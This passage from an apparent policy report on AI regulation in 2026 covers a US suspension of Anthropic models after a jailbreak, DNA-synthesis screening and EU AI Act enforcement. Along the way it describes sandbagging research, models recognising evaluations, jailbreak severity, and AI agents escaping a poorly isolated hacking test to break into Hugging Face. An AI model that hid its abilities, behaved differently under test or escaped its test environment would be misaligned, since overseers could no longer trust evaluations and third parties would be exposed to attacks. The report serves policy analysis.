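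This describes the executive order fairly, but not what happened that month. Altman told his staff that officials were approving customers. Lutnick wrote publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". OpenAI also agreed to the limits less than two weeks after Anthropic lost its two best models, so it knew what the government could do to a company that refused. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the paper on regulating developers as entities, called the result an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules.

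In June and July, the administration ran a permission system in practice, at least for models whose hacking abilities worried it. The system had no application form, published standard or deadline. OpenAI accepted it as a short-term step but said it should not become the long-term default.

Limiting a model to approved customers can still be a sensible precaution, because it gives the people who maintain important software time to find and fix flaws before criminals have similar tools. Anthropic had done this voluntarily with Mythos Preview in April. On 26 June, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, the government reopened Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, while Fable 5 stayed closed. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but it matters less that a model will answer dangerous questions if only trusted organisations can use it.

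The disadvantage is that somebody has to choose the customers. A large bank is more likely to be on the list than a small hospital with outdated software, although the hospital may need more help. The hospital benefits if an approved company fixes software that the hospital uses. Otherwise, it has to wait for the public release, when attackers will get the model too.

### What the order changed

Officials acted quickly. Anthropic closed the models three days after releasing them, within hours of receiving the letter. By comparison, California took four months to sue OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, and the Commerce Department took about two years to blacklist Megaspeed. The order was also specific, since it named two models and left Anthropic's others available.

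The suspension led Anthropic to train a better safeguard against the reported technique, a new classifier that blocks it more than 99% of the time by the company's own measurements. Anthropic says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the case for suspending the model was weaker.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests, which Fable 5 passes to an older model, Opus 4.8. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports complaints about restricted coding tasks and blocked questions on basic biology. Some of these mistakes are hard to avoid because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose customers send a million requests about software security, and 100 of them come from criminals. A classifier that catches 99% of the criminals' requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest would block 99 dangerous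 requests and about 20,000 harmless ones.

It is unclear how much danger the suspension prevented. If GPT-5.5 and several other models could find the same flaws, as Anthropic says, an attacker could have used one of those instead. The suspension would have helped more if someone had been about to extend the jailbreak to the full abilities of Mythos 5. Meanwhile, security staff lost tools they were using to protect their own systems. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, quotes a researcher who called the order an "own goal" for national defence.

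The order also came after release, so the Commerce Department could stop Anthropic from answering more requests but could not take back any answers that attackers had received in the previous three days. The department could not have withdrawn an open-weight model at all. Testing before release had not prevented the problem either. The think tank CEPA notes that both the US and the UK had reviewed Fable 5 beforehand.

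Neither the order nor the request to OpenAI covered how the companies ran their own tests. Officials spent about two weeks checking which customers could use GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful GPT-5.6 model. The attack on Hugging Face began two days after the planned public launch. Sol took part in the attack during OpenAI's own tests, so vetting customers could not have prevented its involvement.

### Who decides that a model is dangerous?

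The Cato Institute objects that the executive branch can withdraw a model without meeting any published criteria, giving reasons or offering an appeal. It warns that a president could call a model dangerous to punish a company for its political views, or for its model's answers if the president considers them "too woke".

Anthropic's history with the administration gives this worry some basis. In February, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In August, a federal judge permanently blocked one version of that label, partly because the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. An appeals court upheld another version in September. According to Rozenshtein, when the government issued the June order, it reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies'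 models with similar hacking abilities. These events don't prove that officials acted out of spite, but the suspicion would have been easier to test if they had published their reasons.

A company can turn to the courts, so Cato's claim that it cannot goes slightly too far. Anthropic has won one case against the Pentagon, and Legion Legaltech sued over the export order. But Congress exempted export decisions from much of the law that people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A company would have to argue that officials had violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers, and it might lose weeks of sales before a judge ruled.

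The security case is that officials sometimes have to act before they know all the facts. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* describes this as stopping the export first and settling the technical merits later. Officials also have good reason not to publish a working jailbreak, because attackers could use it.

An invented example shows the limits of this argument. Suppose a suspension costs Anthropic and its customers $50 million a day, or $950 million over 19 days. If leaving the model available during those 19 days carries a 5% chance of a $20 billion attack, the expected harm is $1 billion, so suspending it is worthwhile even though an attack is unlikely. But if tests in the first three days cut the estimated chance to 0.5%, the expected harm falls to $100 million, which is less than the $800 million cost of keeping the model suspended for another 16 days.

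The need for speed therefore justifies a short emergency order better than an open-ended one. A law could let officials suspend a model immediately but give them, say, three days to show the evidence to the company and a judge with a security clearance. The jailbreak would stay secret, and officials would still have to defend their decision. Anthropic has said it supports government power to block unsafe releases if the process is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

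The administration has instead defended its discretion. In October, Michael compared the administration's use of export controls on AI companies with past limits on encryption. On 4 November, he said the government would set out all the laws that apply to AI developers "in the next week or two", according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. Such a list would help companies, but they still would not know how serious a jailbreak has to be before officials suspend a model.

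### Why dangerous capabilities are hard to measure

Any rule against a capability depends on tests, and a model that fails a test of hacking skill might have succeeded with clearer instructions, better software tools or more time. In OpenAI's tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, GPT-5.6 Sol found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one. OpenAI concluded that Sol was below its "Critical" threshold for cyber risk, but acknowledged that there could be unforeseen risks, especially if people combined the model with other tools.

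A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Taylor, Black and colleagues, one team prepared five models, some of which it had trained to hide their abilities, and a second team could not reliably tell which ones were sandbagging. A little extra training on a single correct example of the task brought out the hidden abilities. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so improvement did not prove sandbagging. Officials who want to use this method need permission to train the model, which is much more access than a customer has.

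Models can often tell when someone is testing them. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling them apart and the human comparison group scored 0.92, on a scale where guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge 1. This does not show that models behave better when they recognise a test, but if one did, officials could approve it based on behaviour that customers would never see.

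Testing safeguards raises a different problem, because all of them have weaknesses. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, but some were much harder to break than others. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak (one that works on a wide range of harmful requests) for biological misuse of one model, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. A safeguard that takes experts seven hours to break would deter many amateurs, though probably not a foreign intelligence service.

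A law that banned any model with a jailbreak would therefore ban every model. Anthropic said the June order's standard, if applied across the industry, would "essentially halt all new model deployments." Officials need a way to tell serious jailbreaks from trivial ones. Anthropic is drafting a method based on four questions with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

| Question | Less serious | More serious |
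|---|---|---|
| How much does the jailbreak add to what existing tools can do? | Weaker public models can do the same | It makes even experts much faster |
| How many kinds of attack does it help with? | One narrow task | Many different tasks |
| How much work does it take to turn it into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many attempts | One or two attempts |
| How easily can people find the technique? | They need specialist knowledge | It is already widely known |

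The Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first question if Anthropic's account is right and high if Sacks's is. Officials could have found out which account is right fairly quickly by giving the same software to weaker models and comparing the results. They should not leave the scoring to Anthropic, which loses sales if the score is high, or to Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and develops its own models.

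## Biological weapons: model safeguards and DNA-order screening

Officials can reduce the danger from a capability without deciding which models are too dangerous to sell. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon with an AI model's help also needs materials, which may include DNA that a company makes to order. Governments can therefore set rules for both the model that gives the advice and the supplier that makes the DNA. Rules for suppliers apply no matter which model the customer used, and they don't restrict AI developers.

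### The developers' own thresholds

Developers use safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. Even under SB 53, each developer decides how much help is too much.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) rates a model as "High" if it could meaningfully help novices create a known biological or chemical threat, and as "Critical" if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new one. Anthropic has two similar thresholds, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. A developer can still sell a model that reaches the lower threshold by adding stronger safeguards.

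Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model was capable enough to require them, and OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT agent in July. Models were by then doing very well on written tests. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to METR (2026). But a written test can't show whether a beginner could use the answers in a laboratory.

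### A trial with 153 beginners

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus they worked with does not cause disease. The models were the best that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered in mid-2025, with the safety classifiers switched off.

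The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). A difference of one person is not evidence that AI made people worse at the tasks. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, which ran the trial, acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

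The trial could also have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. With so few successes, they would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 69% of people kept human cells alive and growing, compared with 55% in the internet group. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps tracked. In a later analysis that combined the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models of mid-2025 therefore probably did not transform what a beginner could do, but the trial does not rule out that they doubled a beginner's chance of success.

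The reasons people failed matter for newer models. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. But according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, the research organisations SecureBio and RAND analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that they often contained incorrect advice from the models. Developers can reduce such mistakes in their next models.

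Automation may also reduce the need for laboratory skills. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes a 2026 project in which OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. The system tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of producing a standard protein by about 40%, although people still had to keep the laboratory running.

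Hong and colleagues gave participants a working laboratory and the DNA fragments they needed, so nobody had to get an order past a supplier. A real attempt would therefore be harder, but the researchers warn against treating their result as a worst case because models and users are both improving. The developers' own Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and advised on its design but had no authority over it.

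### What developers said in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) says that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The company still judged that the model had not reached CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons. These statements are compatible with the trial's result because the trial tested beginners using models about a year older. But they are Anthropic's own assessment, and as of October 2026 nobody appeared to have published a similar trial of that year's models.

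The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also signed an open letter in June, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). They asked for a law requiring DNA suppliers to check their orders. Ossoff (2026), a Democratic senator from Georgia, quotes their warning that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons may "meaningfully erode" in a letter to the White House.

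Asking for rules on another industry was convenient for AI developers. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* says one advantage of screening is that the burden falls mainly on DNA suppliers. But leaders of American companies that make DNA also signed the letter, and they had their own commercial reasons to want a law.

### How suppliers check an order

Biologists routinely buy custom DNA and RNA from specialised companies. Before filling an order, a careful supplier checks who the customer is and whether they have a plausible reason to want the material. It also uses software to compare the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If either check raises a concern, the supplier can ask questions, delay the order or refuse it.

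The two checks work best together. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, so refusing every match would stop useful research. And if the software misses a dangerous sequence, the supplier may still notice that the customer is not a real laboratory.

Screening began as a voluntary practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Private organisations took the first steps against misuse and developed screening software a few years later.

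A voluntary system puts careful suppliers at a disadvantage, because checks cost money and a rival that skips them can charge less. Developers A and B faced the same problem. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that major American suppliers have endorsed a law covering the whole US market. The disadvantage of voluntary checks helps explain their support.

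### Which rules bind

In April 2024, the Biden administration published a framework that required scientists with federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened orders, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The framework relied largely on suppliers' own statements that they screened. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. They issued a new policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months after his deadline.

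| Measure | Whom it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US policy of 5 November 2026 | Buyers with federal life-sciences funding, and the suppliers they use | Binding as a condition of funding, in full from October 2027 |
| S. 3741, a Senate bill | Suppliers of synthetic DNA, with or without federally funded customers | Introduced in January 2026, not law |
| H.R. 10197, a House bill | DNA synthesis in interstate and foreign commerce | Introduced in August 2026, not law |
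| UK screening guidance of October 2024 | Suppliers and buyers | Voluntary when published |
| EU Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025 | Suppliers of synthetic DNA in the EU | A proposal that binds nobody until the EU adopts it |

Under the new US policy, suppliers that want to sell to federally funded customers must verify each buyer's identity, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. They must also use screening software tested by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Newly sold benchtop machines, which let laboratories make DNA on site, must not run any job that approved software has not authorised.

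The penalties fall mainly on the buyers. A scientist who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and one scientist's violation can count against a whole university. PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* gives the maximum civil penalty for organisations under S. 3741 as $750,000, and a large university could lose far more than that in funding. Universities therefore have a strong reason to supervise what their scientists buy.

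But the policy has no penalty for a person without federal funding. The 2025 order had also called for a strategy to extend screening to privately funded buyers, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. NTI finds that the November policy only encourages suppliers to screen every order. A supplier with both federally and privately funded customers may well screen them all for convenience, but one that sells only to private buyers has little reason to pay for screening.

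Experts quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which draws on the journal *Science*, still see the policy as progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT said it would make DNA harder to misuse. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that it does not cover benchtop machines already in use, and that people can alter DNA without making it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted whether NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly.

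The administration used the same approach in July 2026, when it restricted federal funding for research that makes pathogens more dangerous. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that, according to the policy, Congress would have to act to stop such research nationwide.

The U.S. Congress' *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), S. 3741, from Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, would direct the Commerce Secretary to write binding rules for screening DNA orders. A later president could not withdraw these rules as easily as an executive policy. The House bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). NTI wants the next Congress to pass a combined version of the two bills.

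### AI-designed proteins and the screening software

Screening software has traditionally looked for sequences that resemble known dangerous ones. AI design tools can rewrite a protein's sequence while trying to preserve its function, so a dangerous protein might no longer resemble any known threat. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether this would defeat the software.

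Researchers used openly available AI tools to create more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and ran them through four commercial screening systems, according to heise online's *Study*. Thousands of variants got through, according to Microsoft's summary of the study. The researchers then worked with the software's makers to fix the problem. In a second test, the updated systems caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, GlobalSpec reports.

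The 97% applies to the variants most likely to work like the original protein, while the thousands missed earlier came from the full set, so the two figures are not a direct before-and-after comparison. The software's performance on the variants most likely to work matters more, because a variant that no longer works is harmless.

The study found a weakness in the software, but it was done entirely on computers. Nobody knows how many of the variants would have worked, and the researchers did not show that any of them would be dangerous. The study also started from proteins already known to be harmful. According to an expert reaction published by the Science Media Centre, it will be much harder to predict which entirely new proteins might be dangerous.

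The software makers released their fixes before the study appeared, so a rule aimed at one capability can keep up with AI if people keep testing the software and fixing the flaws they find. According to IDT, a DNA supplier, the study recommends testing screening software continuously against new designs. The November policy gives NIST this job, if funding is available.

Officials have also struggled to turn the aim into a rule. From 13 October 2026, suppliers under the 2024 framework were due to look for sequences with dangerous functions, whether or not they resembled a listed sequence. Eleven days before that date, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram 2026) reported that officials had not issued the guidance suppliers needed. The November policy then replaced the framework and left NIST to write new standards.

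### What supplier checks can and cannot do

DNA-order screening can work even when an AI developer refuses to cooperate. Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and American officials have little power over a model from China. ChinaTalk notes that Chinese developers release more of their models openly and have done worse at preventing dangerous biological answers. But a customer who got advice from one of those models would still face the same screening as anyone else. Officials would not have to decide whether the developer was careless, or even know which model the customer had used.

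In an invented example, model safeguards stop 80 of every 100 people seeking help with a weapon, and DNA suppliers stop 80% of the other 20, so four get through. If all 100 use an open-weight model with no safeguards, suppliers still stop 80, and 20 get through. In reality, people who can get past a model's safeguards may also be better at deceiving a supplier, so the two protections together would probably stop fewer than 96.

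The checks work only if nearly all suppliers make them. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, a funder that also supported the novice trial. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80% of suppliers screened and 90% of those caught a dangerous order, 28% of suppliers would still fill it.

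Many of those suppliers are outside the United States. ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers. It calls for putting screening on the agenda of US–China AI talks. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers may start screening to keep access to American customers. A company that sells nothing in the United States would not have this incentive.

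Supplier checks do not change how AI developers behave. In the earlier example, each fast release by developer A or B caused an expected harm of $6 billion. Suppose a third of that harm came from biological weapons and screening prevented 90% of it. The harm from each fast release would fall to $4.2 billion, and if both developers raced, the total for everyone would improve from −$4 billion to −$0.4 billion. Despite this large gain, both developers would still race, and the total would be far below the $10 billion they could reach by being careful.

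The rest of the harm would come from dangers that DNA suppliers cannot affect. Chemical weapons have a similar bottleneck, because they need ingredients that governments already control. But a cyberattack usually needs nothing that a supplier could refuse to ship. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used computers and internet access they already had.

A list of dangerous sequences also covers only the dangers somebody has thought of. In August 2026, *Science* published a study in which researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used AI to design the complete genomes of 16 working viruses, according to Hindustan Times. Those viruses infect only bacteria, and the work may lead to new treatments. But if a future model could design a new kind of pathogen, suppliers would need to know what to look for before anyone ordered it, and they would have to learn that from people who test new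 models, including the developers.

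## Both approaches in one law: the EU AI Act

Screening DNA orders deals with one danger and places no duties on AI developers. The European Union's AI Act combines rules against particular harms with duties on developers. Companies that train very large models must manage the risks, even if nobody has yet found a danger in those models. The Act also prohibits a short list of practices, which since 2 December 2026 has included using AI to make intimate images of real people without their consent. The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), enforces the duties on companies that train large models and shares enforcement of the prohibitions with national authorities.

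### Duties for the largest models

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. Every developer of such a model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the data used to train it.

The developer of a model with "systemic risk" must also test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from cyberattacks, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Publishing the model openly does not remove these duties. The risks include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules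 and new transparency requirements* (2026).

A model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission's *Article 52* says that a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Because developers can estimate their training compute in advance, they may have to notify the Commission before training starts.

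The developer can then contest the classification. According to Technology's Legal Edge (2025), the developer has to show from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk. If the evidence is too weak, the Commission must reject the argument. The developer therefore bears the burden of proof, as it would under a licensing law, but does not need approval before releasing the model.

The Commission itself can also designate a model, for instance after an alert from its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts (Hannes Snellman reproduces the relevant article). This power could cover a capable model below the threshold, such as DeepSeek's V3. California's officials have no such power. Unlike SB 53's main duties, the EU's have no revenue test, so they apply in full to a start-up with no revenue.

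Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice as one way to show that they comply with the Act. Independent experts wrote the code, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is only for developers of models with systemic risk. Tech Policy Press reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code. X, which belongs to the same group as xAI, signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Meta must still comply with the Act, but it has to show this another way.

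These duties go further than SB 53, which developer B could satisfy with a ten-minute discussion of biological risk. Under the EU Act, the Commission could argue that such a discussion was not a proper risk assessment. But a duty to reduce risk leaves a lot of room for argument about how much reduction is enough.

### What the Commission has done

No one could enforce the duties during their first year. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

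Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If Anthropic earned as much in the second half of 2026 as in the first, 3% of its revenue for the year would be about $980 million. That is nearly a thousand times SB 53's maximum for one violation, but only a third of the amount needed to make both racing developers careful in the earlier example. Exclusion from the European market could cost more. If EU customers provided a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, losing them would cost about $6.5 billion a year.

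The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set covered security, outside testing and how developers monitor the use of their models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training material and had not taken part in informal talks with the office. If a developer's answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate the model itself.

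In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, says the requests concerned the Hugging Face attack and the break-ins by an Anthropic model at three other organisations. The EU AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026).

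On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Its sources were anonymous, and a Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. The Commission had not fined any developer under these rules. Proceedings against two American companies would also create political problems, because President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target US firms.

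### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their models when the break-ins happened, and some lawyers say the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the EU would not apply the rules during testing but would apply them if a model escaped the test and affected the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports both views.

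The official's reading would let the Commission act after an accident but do little to prevent one. Suppose two developers run the same badly isolated hacking test, and only one developer's agents escape. The Commission could investigate that developer but not the other, although both were equally careless. Bloomberg's sources suggest a broader reading, in which the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. KultureGeek also notes that the duty to assess and reduce risk covers a model's development. If the courts agree, the Commission could examine a developer's testing before any agents escape.

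OpenAI's defence is stronger for its unreleased research model, which did most of the damage, than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had planned to release to the public two days before the attack. The Commission also has to establish what happened in Europe. According to Bloomberg, it asked both companies whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU. The timing may lead to another dispute, because the attack on Hugging Face came about three weeks before the Commission's powers took effect, although the duties already applied by then.

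Releasing a model raises less of a legal problem, because selling it in the EU clearly brings it under the Act. Virkkunen said that competition might lead some companies to release products without enough testing, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. She added that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. But the Act leaves that decision to the company unless the Commission steps in. A company may also give fewer warnings about its systems if it expects officials to quote them.

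### Burden and dilution

In 2026, the EU changed the Act to make it easier to comply with. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), acknowledges that complying had taken more work than expected, partly because technical standards were late. It adds that consultations had shown a need for clearer rules.

The amendments delayed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems by 16 months for sensitive uses, such as hiring, and by 12 months for AI in regulated products, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. They also simplified paperwork for smaller companies. They replaced a duty to ensure that staff understood AI well enough with a duty to support their learning, without requiring any particular level of understanding.

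The regulation describes these changes as "without reducing the level of protection" for health, safety and fundamental rights. This is hard to accept for the delayed rules, since people affected by a hiring system must wait another 16 months for protection. The claim is more convincing for the most capable models, because the amendments did not postpone the duties on systemic risk.

Those duties could weaken in practice if the Commission rarely uses its powers. Before enforcement began, researchers and civil-society groups urged the Commission to use them "with confidence and resolve", according to Tech Policy Press, which warned that the Act could remain largely obligations on paper. In October, Virkkunen defended the Act, saying that the EU had the tools to deal with AI systems that get out of control and that the rules covered a model's whole life cycle, Arab48 reports. Her claim about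 the life cycle is hard to reconcile with the official's statement that the rules do not apply during testing.

### The ban on intimate images

The same amendments added a ban to the Act's list of prohibited practices. It covers AI systems that create or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. It also covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The regulation cites the spread of "nudification" apps, which make clothed people appear naked, as a reason to act urgently.

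A company may not put an AI system on the market if the system's purpose is to make such material. The ban also covers systems that lack reasonable and adequate safeguards if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from them without significant technical changes, so it extends to general chatbots and image generators. An organisation or professional using an AI system breaks the ban only by using it to make the prohibited material.

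Under the ban, developers may still build models that have the capability, but they must prevent people from using it, for example by removing sexual images from the training data, training the model to refuse, or filtering its output. The regulation considers safeguards adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. A developer therefore can't set its own standard or excuse an ineffective filter by pointing out that its rivals' filters are just as ineffective.

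Officials can test this fairly directly. Suppose they send an image generator 1,000 requests based on methods that users have shared online. If it produces prohibited images 300 times, the result is plainly repeatable and the safeguards are inadequate. If it does so three times, the company and officials could dispute whether that is "sufficiently" unlikely. Where national law allows it, the regulation also lets testers check whether a system produces child sexual abuse material. Without that exception, the test itself could break the law.

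Lawmakers moved quickly. Parliament voted for its first amendments to the bill on 26 March 2026 and approved the final text on 16 June, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The regulation entered into force on 27 July, and companies had until 2 December to make their systems comply.

This was partly because lawmakers added the ban to a bill already under way, which they wanted to finish before the first high-risk rules were due to begin on 2 August. The AI Act also already had a list of prohibited practices, a scale of fines and authorities to enforce it. A country without such a law would have had to create these first, so the eight months partly reflect years of earlier work.

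Breaking the ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). The AI Office enforces the ban for systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models and for systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. National authorities cover most others, including a small app built on somebody else's model. The AI Office's new powers over the systems it supervises, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), include inspecting a company's premises and charging it for the cost of enforcement if it has broken the rules. Such charges could ease the shortage of money and staff that worries supporters of licensing.

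On the first day of the ban, the Commission used a different law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the spread of nudification apps (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). People often find these apps mainly through app stores, so removing an app there can limit its spread even if its maker is abroad and ignores the ban. Screening DNA orders works in much the same way. But an app store cannot remove an open-weight model that people already have on their own computers.

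When the ban took effect, the Commission's guidelines on it were still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027. Companies therefore had to comply before they knew how officials would interpret phrases such as "reasonable and adequate".

### Comparing the two

| | Duties on models with systemic risk | Ban on intimate images |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Developers of models above 10^25 operations, or that the Commission designates | Companies of any size that offer such a system, and organisations or professionals that use one to make the material |
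| Time to take effect | Two years from the Act's entry into force to the Commission's powers, and a third for older models | About eight months from Parliament's first vote |
| What officials must prove | That the developer did too little to assess or reduce a risk | That the system was meant for this purpose, or produces the material repeatedly and lacks adequate safeguards |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of turnover | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
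| Use by early December 2026 | Requests for information, with formal proceedings reportedly planned | Questions to app stores and other services under a separate law |

The ban is clearer because lawmakers were dealing with a harm that had already happened many times. They could describe the images, say who the victims were and list the kinds of safeguard that would help. Nobody can describe a future loss of control as precisely. The duties on systemic risk have to be somewhat vague because they must cover dangers that developers have not yet discovered.

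The difference in fines is harder to justify. Suppose, using invented figures, that officials can prove 60% of breaches of the ban but only 10% of breaches of the duties on systemic risk. A company that breaks the ban then faces an expected fine of up to 4.2% of turnover, while one that neglects a systemic risk faces up to 0.3%. The maximum expected fine is 14 times as large for breaking the ban, although neglecting a systemic risk could lead to far more deaths. To deter both equally, the EU would need to set a much higher fine for neglecting systemic risks or get much better at detecting such neglect.

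Detection may be the more practical option. The AI Office has opened a secure channel for people who work with developers to report breaches, and it can ask a developer for its risk assessments. A maximum fine of 3% would matter more if developers believed officials would notice a neglected warning, such as OpenAI's security alert of 27 June, before an attack rather than months afterwards.

The ban would do almost nothing to restrain a developer that is careless in general. Developer B could install an effective image filter, comply fully with the ban and still restart a dangerous hacking test.

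## Limits on AI that builds AI

The EU's ban on intimate images covers products used by people outside the company that makes them. An AI model's ability to do AI research is harder to regulate this way because developers use it internally, often before the public knows the model exists.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Anthropic said it had not reached this point but that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025.

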